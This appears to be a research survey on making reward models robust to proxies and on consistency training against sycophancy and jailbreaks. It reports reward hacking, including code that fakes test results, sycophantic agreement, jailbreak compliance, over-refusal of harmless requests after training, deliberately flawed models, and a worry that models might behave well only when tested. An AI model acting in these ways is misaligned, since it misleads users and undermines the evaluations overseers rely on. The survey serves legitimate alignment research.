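Editing replies with a language model may introduce new proxies. In the POVID data set, for example, the rejected answers are correct answers with false details inserted, so telling the two apart should require looking at the image. But a reward model that Li and colleagues trained without images still picked the right answer 99.5% of the time. It had learned that irrelevant descriptive detail marks a bad answer. A model trained on the same data with images scored 100% on new POVID pairs but only 47.8%, worse than guessing, on one of the other data sets.

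Crome reduces this risk because its rewritten replies also appear in tied pairs. A reward model that always preferred the style of an "improved" reply would do badly on those ties. The model could still learn to prefer that style only when the reply is on topic. Srivastava and colleagues also made tied pairs by paraphrasing, but they warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. Crome still improved on both benchmarks when a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the edits, so the gains do not depend on one particular editor.

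### Rewarding replies that reveal their prompt

A useful reply usually reveals what the user asked, whereas flattery and padding can go with almost any prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a training signal in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They collected four replies to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from any one of its replies. Features that vary between replies to the same prompt, such as verbosity, are of little use to the decoder.

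Let s be the decoder's squared error, which is low when the reply fits its prompt. The reward model minimizes

−log σ( (r_preferred − r_rejected) + k · (s_preferred − s_rejected) ).

This loss is lowest when r + k·s equals r₀, the score that ordinary training would produce. The learned score r is therefore r₀ − k·s, the ordinary score minus a penalty for replies that don't reveal their prompt.

In 87.7% of 300 test cases, the decoder's error was lower for the original reply than for a longer or more flattering rewrite. The decoder did no better than chance at telling preferred replies from rejected ones, so it adds information that the human choices don't contain. The method raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8% with a 9-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 74.5% with a 2-billion-parameter model, though RRM reached 75.5% with the smaller model.

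Lu and colleagues also compared longer and shorter versions of the same reply. The ordinary reward model scored one length higher in about 75% of pairs, while the new one did so in close to half. They tested the models by selecting among eight replies and did not train a policy. With the new model, the selected replies were about 3% shorter, and their length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, while the unadjusted rate stayed at 41.0%.

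Safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.2% with the larger model. A good refusal may contain little about the harmful request, so the decoder gives it a high error. Lu and colleagues switched the signal off in the most extreme cases, about 7% of the training pairs, but this did not fully solve the problem. They also warn that the signal may reward replies that are on topic but false.

The theory assumes that proxies are independent of the prompt. That assumption is plausible for general praise, but not for agreement with the user's stated opinion. A reply that repeats the user's mistaken claim contains a lot of information about the prompt, so this method could reward it.

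### Using only the human choices

InfoRM, the method Miao and colleagues proposed alongside their simulation, needs no list of proxies and no extra replies. It applies an information bottleneck to the representation S of a reply X, and maximizes

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y),

where Y is the human choice. In the simulation, the gold score kept rising when the policy trained against InfoRM. The researchers also trained policies on real preferences, and GPT-4 compared their replies to a set of requests for help. InfoRM's policy won 54.5% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 12.0%.

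As with backgrounds, a bottleneck can keep a proxy that helps predict the choice. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, therefore added a penalty during policy training. They noticed that replies GPT-4 judged to be reward hacking usually had representations far from those of the original model's replies. The penalty grows with this distance, adjusted for how much the original representations vary in each direction.

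The safeguard helped on prompts that test harmlessness. Without it, an InfoRM policy based on Qwen2.5-7B won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. With the safeguard, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%. But a proxy that stays within the normal range, such as slightly excessive length, would not stand out.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extend InfoRM by splitting the representation in two. In their method, CausalRM, only the first part feeds into the score. The training objective combines several terms:

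- the ordinary preference loss, computed from the first part;
- an information bottleneck on each part;
- a reconstruction loss, which requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation;
- an adversary that tries to predict human choices from the second part, while gradient reversal trains the encoder to make it fail.

It isn't obvious why this should separate quality from length. Length, like quality, predicts people's choices in the training data. The adversary therefore removes length from the second part, and the reconstruction loss rewards the encoder for moving it into the first, where it can affect the score. Only the bottleneck on the first part discourages this.

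Yang and colleagues prove that, under conditions that include sufficiently varied data, unlimited data would determine the features that matter, up to a reversible recoding. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove a related result that holds whether or not the data include a stand-in for the spurious factors. Both results depend on assumptions about how the data arose. Without such assumptions, pooled data can fit two opposite accounts of which feature is stable, as in the example from Lin and colleagues.

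On mathematics problems, CausalRM's average score varied less with solution length than the scores of two methods set up to control for length. Its standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for the other two.

Yang and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred replies and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. On test pairs where the phrase appeared at random, accuracy was 59.2% for the ordinary reward model, 67.1% for one trained with an MMD penalty that targeted the phrase, and 70.6% for CausalRM, which had no information about the phrase. They describe this as a test of flattery, but the phrase neither praises nor agrees with the user.

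They then trained policies on mathematics with four reward models, including GoalRM, which uses a contrastive objective. Before training, the initial policy answered 66.9% of the problems correctly.

| Reward model | Reward model picks the better solution | Policy's answers correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

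The policy trained with CausalRM performed best. In dialogue, it beat the ordinary reward model's policy in 54.8% of comparisons and lost 12.1%. InfoRM's accuracy at comparing solutions was less than two points below the ordinary reward model's, but the policy trained with it became much worse at mathematics. That policy often wrote incomplete solutions without the required box around the final answer, so the grader could not find an answer to mark. Yang and colleagues used InfoRM's recommended settings, which may not suit mathematics. Still, the result shows that a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to how a policy will behave when trained on its scores.

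### Proxies that nobody named

Removing one proxy can leave others in place. Li and colleagues balanced their test sets so that preferred and rejected answers were equally likely to be longer. Reward models without access to the images still did very well, so they must have been using something in the text besides length.

Automated searches can find some of these proxies. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that looks for simple text features that predict the label. In RewardBench 2, a newer set of comparisons, the program found length, list items, formatting marks and apologetic refusals without being told to look for them. In the part of the benchmark about following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate features was a significant predictor. That part may have no such proxy, or it may have one that the program cannot express.

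*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar idea to a reward model's own scores. Its method used 50 pairs of replies to identify six suspected proxies, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Further training on examples based on these proxies made three reward models more robust on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general accuracy.

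Li and colleagues' own remedy does not require a list of proxies. They train a second reward model that sees only the text, and weight each example in the main model's training by

L_text / (L_text + L_full),

where L_text and L_full are the two models' losses on that example. If the text-only model has a loss of 1.2 and the full model 0.4, the weight is 0.75. If the losses are 0.05 and 0.45, it is 0.1. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the text alone is misleading. Average accuracy on unfamiliar data sets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. This works because the researchers knew that judging an answer about an image requires seeing the image. There is no equally simple way to build a model that sees only the flattery in a conversation.

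Any proxy that remains matters more as developers optimize harder. Suppose one reply in 1,000 has an unusual feature that the reward model greatly overrates. A test on random pairs would almost never reveal it. But the chance that a set of replies contains at least one with the feature is 0.8% for 8 replies, 6% for 64, and 63% for 1,000. Whenever such a reply is present, it is likely to get the highest score. Reinforcement learning strengthens the effect, because each time the policy produces such a reply, training makes similar ones more likely.

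A reward model can make answers worse even when it only chooses among 64 replies. Li and colleagues had reward models trained on RLHF-V select answers to MM-Vet, a test of visual understanding. The answers scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 when the ordinary reward model chose them, and 44.5 when the reweighted one did.

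## Does consistency training stop language models following misleading cues?

A language model trained against a reward model that favours agreement may answer a question correctly, but change its answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. *Consistency training* targets it by training the model to respond the same way whether or not the prompt includes the suggestion. It needs no reward model or list of correct answers.

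A plain prompt might be "What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5". The altered prompt adds "I think it's B, but what do you think?" before the question. The sum is the intended feature, and the user's guess is the nuisance.

### Copying answers and copying activations

*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced, works on the model's replies:

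1. Give the model the plain prompt and record its reply, y. Here y is "A".
2. Train the same model to produce y in response to the altered prompt, by minimizing −log π(y | altered prompt).

π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x. If the model chooses A with probability 0.6 after hearing the user's guess, the loss is 0.51. Raising that probability to 0.95 lowers the loss to 0.05. Nothing in the procedure checks whether y is correct, so a model that answers B to the plain prompt learns to answer B to the altered one as well.

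Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed *activation consistency training* (ACT), which works on the model's internal state. A language model splits text into tokens, and its layers successively update a list of numbers for each token. The lists after each layer are the *residual stream activations*. ACT minimizes

the average over layers l and tokens t of ‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²,

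where h is the activation of the model in training and h₀ is the fixed activation of the original model, both at layer l and token t. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, which in this example is the whole question. Matching activations at every position made training unstable. ACT never uses the model's replies.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the plain prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the altered prompt. The model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 65% when they copied activations at only one layer and 49% when they copied none. ACT tries to make the model produce such activations itself.

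### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on multiple-choice questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer. They tested it on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, with and without a wrong suggestion.

| Training | Avoids the user's wrong answer | MMLU accuracy, no suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% |
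| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| BCT's loss, but with replies from an older model | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Preferring the plain-prompt reply to the altered-prompt one | 73.0% | 89.6% |

BCT cut failures from 14.0% to 10.8%, and its loss of accuracy is within the margin of error. ACT's improvement is also within the margin of error, but its 2.5-point loss on MMLU is not. On four Gemma models, which were initially more sycophantic, both methods raised the rate of avoiding sycophancy by about 10 to 15 points. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods reduce sycophancy equally well, which fits the Gemma results better than the Gemini results.

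The fourth row shows why the model should be trained on its own replies. Imitating the older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points.

The researchers also measured resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On one test, Gemini complied with 67.8% of these prompts before training, 52.2% after ACT and 2.9% after BCT. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It answered 98.1% of these before training, 95.2% after ACT and 73.1% after BCT. This is a form of excessive invariance, since the model treats some harmless requests as if they were harmful. The test of harmless requests has only 105 prompts, all chosen to look suspicious, so the model would refuse everyday requests less often. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the problem.

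Training a model to answer two prompts similarly doesn't necessarily make its activations similar. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, the model became less sycophantic, but its activations for the two prompts moved further apart. As with the penalties on nuisance information, the representation can still contain the user's guess without affecting the answer.

### Cues that were not in the training data

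A model could pass these tests by learning to ignore a few familiar phrases. The original BCT paper checked for this with nine kinds of bias, and found that training on one also reduced biased reasoning on the other eight. But BCT needs a version of the prompt without the cue, and some cues can't be removed. For example, a model may favour the first option in a list, and every list has a first option. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that does not require exact pairs of prompts with and without the cue.

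Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that BCT generalizes poorly because its target replies are fixed before training starts. In their version, the model learns from its own current replies:

1. The model in training answers the altered prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model receives the plain prompt and gives the probability it would assign to each token of that answer.
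3. For each token, compute δ = log π(token | altered prompt) − log π₀(token | plain prompt), where π₀ is the frozen copy. Training lowers the average δ.

Suppose the model in training chooses A and B equally often when given the user's guess, while the frozen copy, which isn't given the guess, chooses A 99% of the time. Then δ is 3.9 for B and −0.7 for A, so training makes B less likely. The average δ is a KL divergence, which is zero only when the two models' probabilities match.

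Before this training, three open models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time overall. BCT reduced this to 11.2% and on-policy training to 8.1%. Some of these choices were mistakes the models would have made without a suggestion. After subtracting those, on-policy training removed 76% to 85% of the suggestion's effect, and BCT removed 36% to 72%. The difference in capability was larger for one model, gpt-oss-20b. BCT lowered its scores on science, mathematics and instruction-following tests by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original.

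Han and colleagues also used the method in reverse, giving the frozen copy more information than the model being trained. The copy's prompt might include a note that toddlers should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the trained model's prompt contains only a parent's request for a recipe. The trained model then learns to mention the hazard without the note. On safety topics outside the training data, this worked better than ordinary fine-tuning for two of three models and about as well for the third. Both uses depend on finding a prompt that the original model already responds to well.

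Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, matched two other parts of the network. One version matches attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The other matches the hidden values of the feed-forward (MLP) blocks, which process each token separately. On one held-out test, averaged over five models, attention matching reduced the effect of a misleading suggestion to 2% of its original size and MLP matching reduced it to 19%. Both did better than BCT. On MMLU questions with a suggestion, ACT did best and reduced the effect to 3%. None of the methods helped much on a sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic.

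They also tested whether training Gemma 3 27B against one problem helps with others. The frustration score in the table measures how much the model's replies resemble distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers. Lower is better in every column.

| What the training targeted | Effect of a misleading suggestion (untrained = 1) | Complies with harmful requests | Frustration score |
|---|---|---|---|
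| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
| Sycophancy, by MLP matching | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| Jailbreaks, by BCT | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
| Frustration, by BCT | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

Training against jailbreaks more than halved the effect of misleading suggestions, even though the training data contained no such suggestions. But it didn't reduce this model's compliance with harmful requests, so it is unclear what the model learned. Training against frustration raised that compliance from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

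These sycophancy results don't show whether a model still uses the cues it should. In Irpan and colleagues' data, the user always prefers a wrong answer, so a model could do well by never choosing the user's suggestion, but it would then fail whenever the user was right. A paired sensitivity test would add a sentence that changes the answer, such as "The first 2 is a misprint for 3", which makes B correct. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) concludes that the training makes models follow cues less but doesn't teach them which cues to follow.

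### Models that start with a flaw

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, asked what happens when the model's existing behaviour is bad. They trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four flaws, which produced 108 deliberately flawed models:

- **Reward hacking.** The model might, for example, write code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem.
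- **Emergent misalignment.** After training on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, the model also behaves badly on unrelated topics.
- **A planted proxy.** In restaurant reviews, a mention of the ambiance goes with a rating of 3 or 4 in training, and the test data reverse this link.
- **Sycophancy.** The training data show only users whose arithmetic is right and a model that confirms it. The test is whether the model also confirms wrong answers, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (it is 6).

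They then applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs. Five of the methods generate labels by having the model answer new prompts and using a rule to pick or revise its answers, which the model then trains on. For example, one rule keeps the answer the model is most confident in, and another keeps answers that agree across formats. The other two methods were BCT and ACT. The table gives their average effect, in percentage points, on how often the flaw appeared, based on 20 runs each.

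| Flaw | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Planted proxy | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs but reduced sycophancy in only two. The planted-proxy results and BCT's increase in sycophancy varied too much between runs to be statistically reliable.

On average, the label-generating methods did not change reliance on the planted proxy. Reliance fell in half of the 173 runs, and no method's average effect reached 4 points. We should expect this if a model uses the proxy every time it reads a review, because its answers then agree with one another and the rule does not reject them.

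The increase in sycophancy seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who found a decrease. Africa and Mani explain the difference by noting that consistency training copies the model's behaviour on plain prompts to altered ones. If a model fails on 40% of altered prompts, perfect copying lowers that rate to 5% when the model fails on 5% of plain prompts, but raises it to 60% when it fails on 60% of them. Irpan and colleagues started from models that usually behaved well on plain prompts, and for jailbreaks they kept only the examples where the model refused the plain request. The flawed models were already sycophantic, so their replies to plain prompts often contained the flaw.

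This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the paper's example of a training pair, the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It contains no guess for the model to agree with, so it isn't obvious what a sycophantic reply would look like. Comparing versions of Llama 3.1 gives better evidence. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base models, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the versions that developers had already trained to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences.

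Africa and Mani also proved that methods that choose among several answers by score make a flaw more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it. Suppose a flaw appears in 60% of the higher-scoring half of a model's answers and 40% of the lower-scoring half. The better-scoring of two random answers comes from the higher half three times in four, so it is flawed 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a single random answer. In the experiments, however, scores were only weakly related to whether answers were flawed, so selection can't explain most of the changes.

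In a control experiment, training a model on one unselected reply per prompt reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points but left sycophancy almost unchanged. So some of the benefit comes from training on the model's own text. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is brittle, since the flawed replies varied widely, while sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. Training for agreement between replies reinforces behaviours that appear in nearly all of them.

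They installed these flaws artificially, and flaws that arise in ordinary development may respond differently. The training also affected behavior it did not target. On a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

### Consistent features need not be true

Could a stricter kind of consistency pick out correct answers? *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed using one to find out what a language model knows. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and the paper argues that few other features in a model have this structure. Its method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), leaves the model unchanged and works on its activations:

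1. Turn each question into a contrast pair. For "Is 2 + 2 equal to 4?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both, and subtract the average activation of each group so that the words "Yes" and "No" are harder to tell apart.
3. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and outputs p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that x⁺ and x⁻ are true.

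The probe sees no correct answers. Its loss for each pair is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy that condition, so the second term penalizes low confidence. The loss is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, and 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy this structure too. Let h(q) be any yes-or-no property of the question q, with value 1 or 0, such as whether q mentions a cow. Define a probe by

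p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q).

The first term of the loss is then [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is also 0. The probe has the lowest possible loss on every pair, whether or not h has anything to do with truth.

A real probe is more limited than the proof allows because it can use only what it can read from the activations, so the feature it finds depends on what is prominent there. In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found settings in which CCS and similar methods detected a prominent feature other than knowledge. They expect the problem to persist in future methods, for example when someone needs to separate what a model knows from what a character it is simulating believes. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, "Yes" versus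 "No", but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

BCT avoids this ambiguity because its target is the specific answer that the original model gave to the plain prompt, though that answer may be wrong.

### The case for training on relations between answers

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should optimize language models for self-consistency much more broadly. Ordinary training evaluates each reply separately, and a sycophantic reply can look reasonable by itself. The problem becomes visible only when we compare it with the reply to the same question from a user with a different opinion. They propose maximizing

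L(θ) + λ · (average of φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)),

where L is an ordinary objective for a model with parameters θ, and y₁ and y₂ are its replies to related prompts x₁ and x₂. φ is 0 if the replies stand in the right relation and −1 if they don't.

Their main practical argument is that a relation is often easier to specify than a correct answer. Another language model can judge whether two replies agree even when nobody has checked whether either is correct. They also hope that training on many such relations would teach a general habit of consistency, much as training on varied instructions teaches models to follow new ones.

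A consistency objective can require a model's answers to change in specific ways, as well as to stay the same. If a user changes the sum from 2 + 2 to 2 + 3, the answer should rise by one. If a model learns a new fact, it should reject statements that contradict that fact. An objective that included such relations would penalize a model for ignoring changes that matter, whereas BCT and ACT do not. Other relations could test a model's descriptions of itself. For example, when a model reports 70% confidence, it should be right about 70% of the time, although checking this requires correct answers from outside the model.

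The ordinary objective L is essential. Suppose a model chooses A with probability p on both versions of the sum and otherwise chooses B. Two sampled replies agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

which is 52% when p is 0.6 and 100% when p is either 1 or 0. Training on agreement alone would push p towards 1 if it started at 0.6, but towards 0 if it started at 0.4. It would strengthen whichever answer was already more common.

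Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also avoid contradiction by giving vague, overcautious answers, and that too much consistency could make it rigid where context should matter. A deeper concern is that strong pressure for consistency might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. They reply that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee. The paper argues for a research programme and has no experiments that would settle these questions.

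### Varying the context at test time

Lopez-Paz proposes in December 2026 to use invariance while a model is answering a question. For a language model, he treats the context of a question as its environment. The procedure has four steps, the last of which is optional:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or nuisance factors could change the answer.
2. Have it answer the question from each of those perspectives.
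3. Ask it what stays the same across the answers, and keep only that.
4. Train the model on the result.

For a list of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. An older technique samples many answers to one prompt and takes a majority vote. This method varies the prompt instead, and the model should decline to answer if the answers have nothing in common.

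Lopez-Paz thinks this may work where invariant risk minimization struggled, because a written answer contains more information than a label. A classifier that outputs "water bird" does not reveal why. A language model might write that it doesn't recognize the bird but can see water behind it, which would show that it is using the background as a proxy. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

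Nobody has tested the proposal. The closest method in Africa and Mani's study kept answers that agreed across formats. The label-generating methods as a group did not reduce reliance on the planted proxy. Changing the perspective alters more than changing the format does, so it may expose more.

Lopez-Paz acknowledges a more basic limit, which is that one model's answers from different perspectives are not independent. If three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, all three are wrong together only 0.1% of the time. That figure can rise to 10% if one model gives all three answers and the errors come from its training text. For example, a model whose training text repeatedly gave Berlin as the capital of France could give that answer whether it was responding as a geographer, a historian or a diplomat. Varying the context can reveal errors caused by a question's framing, but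 finding errors shared by every context requires other models, outside documents or experiments.
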